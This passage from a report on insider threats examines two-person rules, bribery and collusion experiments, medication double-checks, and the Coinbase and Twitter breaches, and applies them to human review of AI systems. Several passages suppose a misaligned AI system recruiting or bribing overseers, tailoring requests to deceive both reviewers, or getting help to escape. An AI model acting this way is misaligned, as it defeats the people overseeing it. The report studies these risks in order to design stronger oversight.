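The rule was especially relevant to system administrators, who maintain computers and can often read what is stored on them. It became one of 40 measures against insiders that the NSA called Secure-the-Net. The director wanted all 40 complete by June 2015, but that month the agency told Congress it had finished 34.

The Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the 40, choosing ones it considered particularly important for security. Its report, published in August 2016, found that the NSA had implemented two of them effectively and two partially. Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms was one of the two partially implemented. Staff followed consistent procedures for authorising people to enter. But the auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys to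 equipment inside the rooms. The auditors did not choose the sites at random, so the result doesn't show what share of all NSA sites had the problem.

Two people who enter a server room together may then work at opposite ends of it. If the racks are unlocked, either could reach a server while the other is busy. By the Air Force's standard, this would be a violation if it gave one of them an opportunity to tamper unobserved. A rule about entering rooms also doesn't restrain an administrator who can do the same damage over the network from a desk.

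The other three measures could have made up for some of this. The NSA had not fully introduced technology to monitor what administrators and other privileged users did. It had also failed to reduce the number of privileged users, or the number of people allowed to move data on removable media. So while the two-person rule was incomplete, more people had sufficient access than the agency had intended.

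The problem continued after the audit, reported in FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), became public. In 2018, the NSA's own inspector general found that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person controls on its data centres and equipment rooms. A year later, six years after Snowden's leaks, the inspector general again cited rooms without proper two-person protection, according to Defense One (2019).

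Partial compliance gives much less protection against insiders than against accidents. If staff follow a two-person rule 95% of the time, a partner will be present for about 95% of honest mistakes, but someone planning a theft can wait for a time when no partner is there.

Bunn and Sagan describe a predictable gap of this kind at a Russian nuclear institute. Staff leaving a store of weapons-grade material had to walk through two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays the institute turned off the American monitor, the more sensitive of the two, because work in the building next door triggered it. Every employee knew about this. A company that suspends its two-person rule every weekend because too few reviewers are working would give insiders a similarly predictable opportunity.

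### Two managers under one threat

In 2004, robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers working together. The robbers, who allegedly had links to the Provisional Irish Republican Army, kidnapped the families of two managers and forced the managers to help. The managers knew what they were doing and could have refused, but only by risking their families' lives.

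Multiplying the managers' individual risks would have made the vault seem far safer than it was. Suppose each manager had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being coerced in a given year. If these events were independent, the chance that criminals would coerce both in the same year would be 1 in 100 million. But criminals who know that a vault needs two managers will plan to coerce both, and one successful plan is enough. The chance is then close to 1 in 10,000, about what it would be if the vault needed only one manager.

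Bunn and Sagan count the robbery as an insider conspiracy because two insiders took part. For choosing a defence, it is better to treat it as a common-cause failure, since both managers were coerced and neither had to persuade the other to commit a crime. Better vetting or a more honest partner for each manager would not have helped. A bank can protect itself better by ensuring that two coerced people are not enough to carry out a robbery. For example, it could require confirmation from someone at another site or limit how much money can leave in one night.

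Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 known American spies in Herbig's database. Yet Bunn and Sagan cite a study of major crimes that found coercion often succeeds. The two findings are compatible because a spy usually has to cooperate for months or years, which gives a coerced person many chances to seek help, whereas the bank managers had to cooperate only briefly. Releasing an AI system might take minutes, so the robbery is probably the better comparison.

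### How often insiders work together

In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet security planners often assume that conspiracies are too unlikely to worry about. Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material. Most of the experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together.

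In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies made up about 10% of insider crimes. To see how far this is from independence, imagine teams of ten people, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an insider in a given year. When the chances are this small, the share of teams with any insider that have at least two is approximately:

(n − 1) × p / 2

Here n is the size of the team and p is the per-person rate. The result is 0.045%, or about one affected team in 2,200. The share of conspiracies in the database is more than 200 times higher. To reach 10% with independent failures, each person would need about a 2% chance each year of becoming an insider. Even then, two insiders on a team would have to discover each other before they could conspire.

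The 10% also gives a rough limit on how much a two-person rule can achieve. If the rule prevented every crime by a lone insider and none by several insiders, about 10 of every 100 crimes like those in the database would remain, a tenfold reduction. Among the 62 crimes that Hoffman and colleagues studied, 20 involved at least two insiders, so by the same reasoning the rule would reduce the total only about threefold. Both reductions are far smaller than the thousandfold one expected if each person failed independently 1 time in 1,000.

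These figures could be too pessimistic, because an organisation that assigns partners well can separate many conspirators. They could also be too optimistic, because some lone thieves would look for an accomplice if they needed one. The databases can't show which is true, because they omit conspiracies that nobody discovered and may omit those that collapsed when someone refused to join.

The two-person rule may be most likely to stop insiders who aren't motivated by money. Schouten reports that in Hoffman's study, money was the motive in 92% of the cases where insiders conspired with other insiders, but only 68% of those with a lone insider. Most of the other lone insiders acted out of emotional disturbance, including anger at their employer. It is probably easier to recruit a colleague by offering a share of stolen money than to find one with the same grudge. The groups are small, so the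 difference could be partly due to chance.

### Choosing the partner

Assigning partners at random means that two conspirators can be paired only by luck, and it also makes coercion harder. Suppose a bank has ten managers who can help open the vault, and picks two of them at random just before each opening. There are 45 possible pairs, so criminals who had coerced two managers in advance would have only a 1 in 45 chance that the bank picked both. If they had coerced five, the chance that both chosen managers were among them would be 22%. This protection works only if the bank keeps its choice secret until the managers are needed, because otherwise criminals can wait for the announcement and threaten the chosen pair.

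Random assignment within one office does little to counter influences that affect the whole office. Half of the launch officers at Malmstrom were implicated in the cheating inquiry, so random assignment there would often have paired two implicated officers. Partners from different units are less likely to share friends, a manager or a grievance. The Air Force applies a version of this separation when it forbids the person controlling entry to a no-lone zone from forming a team with anyone inside. During some missile maintenance, technicians must also confirm a door seal's serial number with someone off the site when they attach the seal and again when they break it.

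The outside confirmation is valuable because seals alone are weak. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in which the researchers could defeat every type without the usual inspections revealing it. The Air Force does not accept tamper-detecting devices as a substitute for two people when protecting certain codes and components.

A partner from another unit may know less about the work, however, and miss a wrong step. Suppose a close colleague notices 90% of wrong steps, but has a 10% chance of being compromised whenever the first person is. That colleague would stop 81% of a compromised person's wrong steps. A partner from another unit with only a 1% chance of being compromised must notice at least 82% of wrong steps to do better. Training people in two units to do the same job can provide independence and knowledge, but it costs more than using whoever is available from another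 unit.

Giving partners separate information prevents either from acting alone even when nobody is watching. For some maintenance work, the Air Force splits the combinations of two locks so that neither side knows both. It also keeps people who know how to misuse a nuclear weapon off the two-person teams that could reach one. This rule applies to people with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about ways to defeat the protections on nuclear weapons.

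For decisions about AI, partners also need separate evidence. If both read the same summary written by the AI system, one false statement can mislead them both. Each should be able to examine the original files and records, and should reach a view before hearing the other's.

### The price of a second person

A retired Navy cryptologist who commented on Schneier's 2005 post remembered the rule after Walker's arrest as a "scheduling nightmare". The Navy divided staff into two groups, one with the combination to a safe's outer lock and the other with the combination to the inner lock. This is one person's recollection, but scheduling would be difficult because somebody from each group had to be available at all times.

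Suppose two people each know how to open a safe alone, and each is available 80% of the time. At least one will be available 96% of the time. If each knows only half of what is needed, both must be there, which happens 64% of the time. If three people knew each half, the safe could be opened 98% of the time, but the organisation would need six trusted people instead of two.

Dillon and colleagues say the rule required a lot of people and equipment. Ships could usually meet its requirements, but ground forces had trouble finding enough qualified people, safes and places to lock things up. The Navy department had granted waivers to tactical units, so by 1992 the rule affected only Marine units at their home bases. The paper argues for more flexible procedures, so its authors had reason to emphasise the burden, but the waivers show that the department thought the burden was too great in the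 field.

Commanders can also abandon a rule without a formal waiver. The 1985 commission found that the Defense Department often did not enforce security procedures that seemed to interfere too much with its mission. The commission still recommended that staff generally not work alone near top-secret material, and suggested requiring two people to be present when anyone copied classified documents. It allowed waivers of the policy on working alone because it recognised the practical difficulty.

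Bunn and Sagan attribute the same behaviour to individual employees' incentives. Security procedures take time away from work that might earn a promotion, and managers sometimes tell staff to bend the rules to meet a deadline. Friendship makes the rule easier to skip, because asking a trusted colleague to wait for a second person can feel like an accusation. Each time somebody skips the rule without harm, it seems less necessary. But malicious insiders are so rare that skipping the rule will almost always be harmless, even in an organisation that badly needs it.

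Bunn and Sagan say that removing unnecessary rules makes people more willing to follow the rest. They quote one estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or worse. The estimate comes without supporting data, but it is sensible to limit a two-person rule to the decisions that need it, because each one takes up a second person's time. Suppose a company's AI agents make 200 requests a day and a careful review takes ten minutes. A second review of every request would add more than 33 hours of work a day, enough to occupy four full-time employees. If only five of the requests could cause irreversible harm, a second review of those five would add 50 minutes.

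## What experiments show about adding a second checker

In the databases of insider crime, conspiracies make up from a tenth to a third of cases. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 report on workplace fraud in which 51% of cases involved people working together. None of these figures includes crimes that a second person prevented. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who acts alone and who needs a partner's agreement, then counts how often each group does wrong.

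### Bribing one official or two

Businesses and governments often use a version of the two-person rule, called the "four-eyes principle", against corruption. Schikora (2011) could find no earlier evidence that it worked, so he tested it in a game with 192 participants at the University of Munich, reported in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*.

Some participants played bribers and others played officials, and they kept the same partners for ten rounds. In each round a briber could offer up to 12 units of money, worth 5 cents each, and Schikora tripled the offer. An official who accepted could keep the bribe and do nothing, or could return the favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost outsiders 24. In some sessions the outsiders were other participants, and in others the loss came out of a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

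When there were two officials, both had to agree. They voted separately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, one refusal blocked the deal.

Lone officials completed 25% of the possible deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If each official in a pair had been willing 25% of the time, independently of the other, pairs would have completed about 6%. Splitting the bribe made officials a little less willing, but bribers responded by offering more.

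The extra corruption came from officials who refused at first and then gave way. When each official in a pair received the full bribe, the two disagreed at first in 32% of deals, and 73% of those deals still ended in corruption. When the pair split the bribe, 53% of initial disagreements did. If any refusal in the first vote had been final, pairs would have completed about 24% of deals with full bribes and 22% with split bribes. That is roughly the same as a lone official, so adding a second official would still have done little to reduce corruption.

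Schikora also sorted the officials' messages into 132 statements, of which 12% mentioned the harm to outsiders and 56% discussed how to earn more. His explanation is that two people are better than one at working out that returning favours brings larger bribes later, and that the person with the more profitable argument persuades the other.

The game probably makes a second official look worse than he would in real life. It counts an official who keeps the bribe and does nothing as uncorrupt, so in some of the deals that lone officials failed to complete, they were cheating the briber rather than refusing to harm outsiders. Pairs may have been just as honest as lone officials but better at keeping a corrupt bargain. An official gains from keeping a bargain only if there are more rounds to come, and an AI system may need an overseer's help just once. The 47% figure also comes from only 16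 pairs.

### Why later bribery experiments disagree

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups in Germany and China. The published data, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), cover 504 students. In both countries, groups were more corrupt than individuals, whether they were offering bribes or taking them. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups.

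Two other experiments are more favourable to the four-eyes principle. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to agree to pay. This made no difference when participants played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the principle significantly reduced corruption because it made the outcome of a bribe less certain. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. An AI system that works with both overseers every day could similarly learn what they would accept, which is a reason to choose a second reviewer who has little contact with it.

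In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) noted that groups could talk among themselves in the experiments by Schikora and by Frank and colleagues, while the two bribers in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment could not. She tested whether this mattered with 177 participants at the University of Passau. Two officials had to accept each bribe, and participants changed partners every round. In half the experiment, the two officials could chat for 30 seconds first.

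Without the chat, officials individually accepted 50% of bribes, and both partners accepted 25%, exactly as expected if they decided independently (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). With the chat, officials individually accepted 52%, but both partners accepted 41% instead of the 27% expected if they decided independently. Talking barely changed the average official's willingness to take a bribe, but it made partners agree more often, 79% of the time instead of 50%.

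The chat acted as a common cause and raised joint failures by more than half. However, Horten's work is a student seminar paper, and she paid participants in snacks. Each participant also made several decisions, so the evidence is weaker than her count of 178 bribes suggests.

### Partners who profit together

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, showed that partners will also cheat without being offered a bribe. They put 280 participants in Germany into pairs. One partner rolled a die in private and reported the number. The other saw the report, then rolled a second die in private and reported that number. If the two reported numbers matched, each partner earned that many euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

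Pairs reported a match 81.5% of the time, whereas honest pairs would have reported one about one time in six, or 16.7%. Half of those who rolled second reported a match in all 20 rounds, which would almost never happen by chance.

Weisel and Shalvi then changed the second partner's pay in other pairs, and had 36 more people roll both dice alone. If nobody hides a real match, the share of non-matching rolls that people misreported as matches is:

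(r − 1/6) / (5/6)

Here r is the rate of reported matches.

| Arrangement | Matches reported | Non-matching rolls misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest (expected) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Both partners earn the number that matches | 81.5% | 78% |
| Second partner earns €1 for any match | 61% | 53% |
| One person rolls both dice alone | 55% | 46% |
| Second partner earns €1 whether or not they match | 41.5% | 30% |

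When only the first partner could gain from a match, misreporting fell by more than half, though some people still lied purely for their partner's benefit. Paying the first partner a fixed amount instead had a similar effect, even though the second partner still reported last and still profited from a match.

Weisel and Shalvi think that people feel torn between honesty and loyalty to a partner, and that sharing the profit equally makes loyalty easier to choose. Partners also took cues from each other. Five of the people who rolled first reported a six every time, and all five of their partners always reported a match. Only five of the other 15 partners always reported a match. An experiment with 236 people in the United Kingdom produced similar results, and doubling the payments made no difference.

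Later work supports the main finding. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 10,923 participants in 21 kinds of task where a group could lie for money. People lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as a task went on. They lied less when the lie harmed someone outside the group.

In all these tasks, partners had little reason to fear each other. Andrighetto and colleagues changed that by letting people who had cheated together also cheat each other. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of six. They managed to cheat together when everyone could see how everyone else had behaved, but when they knew only about their current partner, they often betrayed each other and cooperated poorly. Overseers who have worked together for years would also know a lot about each other.

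### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Most second checks look for honest mistakes, which are far more common than bribes. Children's hospitals have long required two nurses to check many medicines before giving them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in one hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

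The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5% of them, but only 36 of these checks, covering 1% of the doses, were independent. Nearly all the others were what the researchers call primed checks, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result. For instance, a nurse who hears the expected dose before measuring it is likely to look for that number.

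Where the hospital required double checks, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check than without one, but this could easily have been chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase, partly because few doses went unchecked. There were so few independent checks that the data provide almost no evidence about them.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses, and the errors were potentially less serious. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help pays more attention to the answer. Or careful nurses may ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes anyway. If nurses mostly asked for help with difficult doses, the checks reduced the odds of an error by more than 29%.

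Other studies don't settle whether a second check reduces errors. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies, three of them good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule.

Trials with planted errors can test independent checks directly, but their results conflict. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to check medicines alone or together in a simulation. The nurses who double-checked found more errors. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?*, published in March 2026, ran 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses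 from two children's hospitals and required each nurse in a double check to verify everything separately. The researchers report in Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that double-checking nurses were 10% less likely to detect the errors than nurses working alone.

They blame social loafing, which Sagan called shirking. If the two nurses' misses are independent, the loss of effort would have to be large. For example, if a lone nurse finds 50% of errors and a pair finds 45%, each nurse in the pair finds only 26%, about half of what a nurse finds alone. But if some errors are hard for every nurse to spot, a second nurse adds little even if both work as hard as they would alone, and a smaller loss of effort would be enough to explain the result.

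Both trials are small, and their results might conflict only by chance. The paper on the 2026 trial also describes what happened when a hospital stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase, though a small increase in something as rare as a death could easily have gone unnoticed. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year British programme that should provide better evidence, because it includes a trial of replacing routine double checks with safer single checks across hospital wards.

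A requirement for two nurses can also turn into a formality. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of an available colleague and the belief that a particular check was unnecessary led nurses to skip checks.

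### What separates a useful check from a formality

Westbrook and colleagues found that two people rarely reach verdicts independently unless the procedure makes them. The officials in Schikora's experiment voted separately but could then see each other's votes and change their own. An AI company could have its software hide each reviewer's verdict until both have submitted one, and send disagreements to a third person instead of asking the two to settle them.

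The reviewer's pay matters too. If two engineers both receive a bonus for finishing a project on time, they are in the same position as Weisel and Shalvi's partners who both gain from a match. A reviewer from another project, on a fixed salary, has less reason to approve a doubtful request. But people on fixed pay still misreported 30% of non-matching rolls to help a stranger, so a friend would probably be a poor reviewer even if they had nothing to gain.

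Letting people choose their reviewers adds another risk. Andrighetto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gross and colleagues in which participants could keep or change their partners. Even people who reported their own rolls honestly tended to stay with a dishonest partner, because they profited from the partner's lies. Similarly, a programmer who would never approve dangerous code might keep choosing a colleague who approves everything quickly. Differences in rank can also weaken a check. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation. For the same reason, a junior reviewer may add little to a senior engineer's decision.

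Finally, each checker needs to be accountable for their own verdict. None of these experiments compared accountable checkers with unaccountable ones, so the evidence is indirect. Social loafing should be weaker if a record shows which checker missed a planted error. Accountability can also discourage people from coming forward, as it probably did among the officers who cheated at Malmstrom. In Scientific American, Leib suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in a group's dishonesty so that they report it earlier.

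### How far students and nurses can stand in for AI overseers

The participants in the bribery and dice experiments were mostly strangers playing for small sums, with almost no risk of punishment. Schikora's participants earned about €14 on average, and his instructions never mentioned bribery. An overseer who helps an AI system escape could lose a career or go to prison, and a partner could report the attempt. Leib and colleagues found more lying in laboratories than in the field, and more among younger people. The 47% and 81.5% are therefore poor estimates of p or of how often two overseers would collude.

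The differences between conditions are more useful than the rates themselves. People probably coordinate better after talking, whatever the stakes, and a reviewer who shares the reward has more reason to approve in an office than in a laboratory, because the reward is bigger. These student experiments can't show how people respond to an AI system that persuades or deceives them, since money was the only temptation in the games.

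Nurses are more like inattentive overseers. As professionals, they perform the same check many times a day and rarely find anything wrong, much like programmers who approve an AI agent's requests. But code reviewers may have no correct answer to check against, as nurses do when they compare a dose with a prescription. A misaligned AI system could also tailor a request to mislead both reviewers, whereas a medicine label is the same for every reader. The results from nurses therefore probably overstate how much a second checker would help against this kind of attack.

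An AI company could get more relevant evidence by randomly assigning planted test requests to one reviewer, two who see each other's verdicts, or two who don't, and comparing the catch rates. If pairs caught no more than single reviewers, the second signature would be delaying requests without improving protection.

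## The bribery of Coinbase's outsourced support staff

The students in Schikora's experiment played for a few euros and risked nothing by taking a bribe. In 2024 and 2025, criminals offered far larger sums to overseas support agents for Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, and these agents had jobs to lose. They needed to look up customers' accounts to answer questions, and some worked for outsourcing companies rather than for Coinbase itself. An AI company that hired contractors to review its models' requests would have a similar workforce of modestly paid people at many sites, each with access useful to an attacker.

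### What the criminals bought

Coinbase (2025) told investors on May 15 that criminals had emailed the company four days earlier, demanding money to keep stolen customer data private. The criminals had paid several support workers outside the United States to collect the data from systems the workers used for their jobs. The data included names, addresses, account balances, images of passports and driving licences, and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. It did not include passwords, and none of the workers could move customers' money.

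The criminals therefore still had to trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), they wanted a list of customers they could contact while pretending to be Coinbase. They also demanded $20 million from the company. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

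Coinbase reported that the breach affected 69,461 people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025). That was less than 1% of the customers who traded in a typical month, but Coinbase first estimated that the breach would cost it $180 million to $400 million. During 2025 it paid $311.2 million in customer reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to the annual report reprinted in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That is about $4,500 for each person affected.

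*Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) connected part of the theft to a service centre in Indore, India. TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company that has supplied support staff to Coinbase since 2017, ran the centre. A source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs workers in India earn $500 to $700 a month.

Lawyers for Coinbase customers have sued TaskUs. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes their allegations that the criminals paid $200 for each picture of a customer's account and that one agent sometimes took 200 pictures in a day. At that price, she would have earned about a month's wages from three pictures and $40,000, or roughly five to seven years' wages, from a day of 200. TaskUs says the allegations are entirely without merit.

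If the criminals had paid $200 for every affected customer, the bribes would have come to about $14 million. Coinbase's payments in 2025 were more than 20 times that.

### How long the thefts lasted

Coinbase told Maine that the breach occurred on December 26, 2024, and that it discovered the breach on May 11, 2025, the day the ransom email arrived. The customers' lawyers allege that the thefts began in September 2024. Former TaskUs employees told Reuters, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2025), that TaskUs caught an agent photographing her work screen with her own phone. A person familiar with the matter said this happened in January 2025, and several sources said Coinbase heard about it immediately.

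Coinbase agrees that it knew something was wrong before May. In the previous months, its security monitoring had detected support agents looking at data without a business need, and the company had fired them. It concluded that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after the email arrived.

A company that finds a bribed agent should check the others immediately, because dismissing that agent does not stop the briber from approaching someone else.

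### A rough rate of acceptance

TaskUs says that two of its employees stole data. The customers' lawyers, citing a former employee, allege that those involved recruited colleagues and that team leaders and operations managers took part. Coinbase says it also cut ties with "other overseas agents", and TaskUs says the campaign affected other outsourcing companies. So more than two people were probably involved, even if TaskUs is right about its own staff.

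In January 2025, TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore. If those 226 were the whole workforce at the site and two took bribes, the bribery rate was 0.9% over about five months. With only two cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%.

The rate among people who received an offer could be much higher, because the criminals may not have approached all 226. Coinbase's chief executive said in a video, transcribed by the law firm Silver Miller, that the criminals had been approaching agents "looking for a weak link". This suggests that some agents refused, but the number of offers is not public. The table shows how the rate depends on that number. It includes a hypothetical case in which ten agents accepted, since the lawyers allege a wider conspiracy.

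| Agents who received an offer | Rate if 2 accepted | Rate if 10 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 50% |
| 50 | 4% | 20% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |
| 226 | 0.9% | 4.4% |

Even 0.9% is thousands of times higher than the rate of known espionage among cleared Americans, which is around one in a million a year. Vetting and the threat of prison probably explain some of the gap, but much of it may be because few cleared people receive an offer.

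Leaving aside people who volunteer, the per-person rate is the product of two chances:

p = a × c

Here a is the chance that a worker receives an offer in a given period, and c is the chance that a worker who receives one accepts it. If criminals approach one worker in 100 and one in ten of those accepts, p is 0.1%. If no criminal has targeted a company, a and p are both close to zero whatever c is, so a clean record there is poor evidence that the staff would refuse a bribe. An AI system in daily contact with all the staff could raise a to nearly 1 by trying to recruit everyone, although it would need money or something else to offer them.

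The Coinbase figures may also overstate c for an ordinary worker. Criminals don't choose people to bribe at random, and if agents recruited their own colleagues, as the lawyers allege, they would have asked the ones they thought most likely to agree.

Low pay probably made the agents more likely to accept bribes. Sergio Garcia, who runs a cryptocurrency investigations company, told Weiss and Roberts that low wages often make support agents easier to bribe. Coinbase responded partly by opening a support centre in the United States, where wages are higher. But $40,000 for a day's work would tempt many well-paid people too. TaskUs has also alleged, without giving details, that Coinbase's own employees were involved.

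Outsourcing also leaves the client dependent on the contractor to tell it who has access and what has gone wrong. TaskUs and Coinbase now disagree about who was involved, and each has a financial reason to blame the other.

### The agents who refused

Outsiders can't count how many people turn down bribes. Someone who refuses and tells nobody leaves no record, and if someone does report an offer, the employer may keep the report private.

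The former employees who spoke to Reuters said the bribery was discovered through an agent who was taking photographs, and they did not mention anyone reporting an offer. If 20 agents had refused a bribe and each had independently had an even chance of reporting it, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been about one in a million. So probably few agents refused, most of those who refused kept quiet, or their reports were not acted on. If team leaders were taking part, agents would have had good reason not to report an offer to them.

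A client can reduce this problem by letting its contractors' staff report bribe offers directly to it and paying them when they do. A reward of a month's wages would be far less than a $40,000 bribe, but the agent could collect it without committing a crime. Coinbase offered its $20 million reward after the data had been stolen. In December 2025, its chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

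### Deception at Twitter

In July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Joe Biden, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and others, and used them to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The hackers telephoned employees, pretended to be from Twitter's IT department and obtained their login details. The New York Department of Financial Services investigated and found no evidence that any employee had knowingly helped, according to SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*. The hackers deceived four employees, according to a law firm's summary of the findings on JD Supra.

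Some employees reported the hackers' calls to Twitter's internal fraud team. The hackers still succeeded, because at least one other employee believed them and the attack took only about 24 hours. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), the hackers targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36. They made about $118,000.

In *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid*, Menn, Paul and Satter (2020) cite two former employees who said that more than 1,000 Twitter employees and contractors could use the internal tools that change an account's settings. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter’s Security Woes Included Broad Access to User Accounts* (2020) puts the number of workers who reset accounts and dealt with violations at 1,500.

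Some of the employees the hackers first deceived did not have access to these tools. The hackers used their logins to learn how Twitter worked and to identify colleagues who had access. An organisation that counts only people with sufficient access can therefore underestimate its risk, because an attacker may reach those people through other employees' accounts.

Twitter said only that the hackers had targeted a small number of employees. If the hackers called 40 employees, they deceived one in ten. Deception may well succeed more often than bribery, since it works on people who would never knowingly do wrong.

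Bribery and deception call for different precautions. Better pay, background checks and the threat of prosecution might discourage someone from taking a bribe, but they do little to protect an employee who believes a caller is from the IT department. Training staff to recognise false callers helps with that, but it does not stop an agent who has agreed to sell data. Deceived employees also have less reason than bribed ones to hide what happened, so they may report it once they realise.

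Limiting access helps in both cases. Menn and colleagues report that after a rogue employee briefly deleted President Donald Trump's account, Twitter reduced the number of people who could change national leaders' accounts. They suggest this may be why the hackers took over Biden's account in 2020 but not Trump's. This is only one example, and the hackers may never have tried to take Trump's account.

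### Limits on volume, and logs that someone reads

An organisation can also limit how much each person does with their access. The amount of data one insider can steal depends on two things:

records stolen = records copied per day × days before detection

The lawyers allege that one agent's phone held data on about 10,000 customers, which would take 50 days to copy at 200 records a day. If the software had let each agent open only 40 accounts a day, and an alarm had led to this agent's suspension after five days, she could have copied at most 200 records. Neither control would have required anyone to judge her character beforehand.

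The software could go further and let an agent view a customer's account only when that customer has asked for help, but agents must not be able to create the requests themselves. In 2017 and 2018, some Twitter contractors made up help-desk inquiries to look at celebrities' accounts, according to former employees cited by TechCentral.

A limit on volume does not help when one act, such as releasing an AI system, is enough to cause the harm. An organisation has to give fewer people access or require two people to make such decisions. John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, told Menn and colleagues that changing key settings on any account with more than 10,000 followers should require two people.

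Logging every use of a tool makes misuse easier to trace. Twitter had improved its logging before it was attacked. But as Menn and colleagues point out, logs help prevent a breach only if they trigger alarms or someone constantly reviews them. Coinbase's monitoring detected improper access, yet the criminals still obtained data on tens of thousands of customers.

Good logs can also protect honest staff. If TaskUs is right that only two employees stole data, the other 224 people it laid off in Indore had done nothing wrong. The customers' lawyers allege that TaskUs carried out the layoffs because it could not identify everyone involved. Logs can narrow the search by showing which agents opened accounts that no customer had asked about, though they can't record someone photographing a screen.

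### What narrower access costs

After the 2020 attack, Twitter sharply reduced access to its internal tools and warned that it would be slower to help with accounts, review reported tweets and process developers' applications. Reported tweets can include threats and harassment, so slower reviews could harm users.

Suppose 1,000 support agents each handle 50 inquiries a day, and 10% of the inquiries require access to sensitive records. A company could restrict those records to 100 agents, who would need to work at full capacity to handle the 5,000 inquiries a day. If ten of them were ill, 500 customers would have to wait. Managers see that queue every day but may never see the theft that the restriction prevents, so they are likely to keep granting exceptions.

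Access may have widened again at Twitter. A whistleblower alleged that about 4,000 employees could take over any account, according to IAPP's *New claims allege more Twitter privacy issues* (2023), though this figure may not cover the same tools as the earlier counts. Former employees told Bloomberg that Twitter's board had received repeated warnings since 2015 about broad access.

Narrowing access also makes each remaining person a more valuable target. Cutting the number of people with sufficient access from 1,000 to ten reduces the risk about a hundredfold only if p stays the same, and attackers who concentrate on those ten will raise p.

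Limiting access to a few workers protects much better against a recruiter who can approach the whole staff than against one who has time for only some of them. If criminals can approach 20 people, each with a 0.9% chance of accepting, and all 1,000 workers have access, the chance that at least one accepts is about 16%. If only ten workers have access, the criminals can approach all ten, and the chance falls to about 9%, roughly half. Against an AI system able to approach everyone, the same change would lower the chance from over 99.9% to about 9%.

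The criminals could also offer each of the ten more money, since they would have fewer people to bribe. A small group with sole control over accounts also has more power to favour friends or punish critics, and fewer colleagues who could notice. Someone outside the group, with no access to the accounts, should review what it does.

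## When an AI system wins people over, or tries to

Unlike Coinbase's bribed agents, Blake Lemoine broke his employer's rules because he believed that an AI system deserved his help. In June 2022 Lemoine, a senior software engineer at Google, made public his conclusion that LaMDA, a chatbot the company was developing, was sentient, meaning capable of feelings and experiences of its own.

### Lemoine and LaMDA

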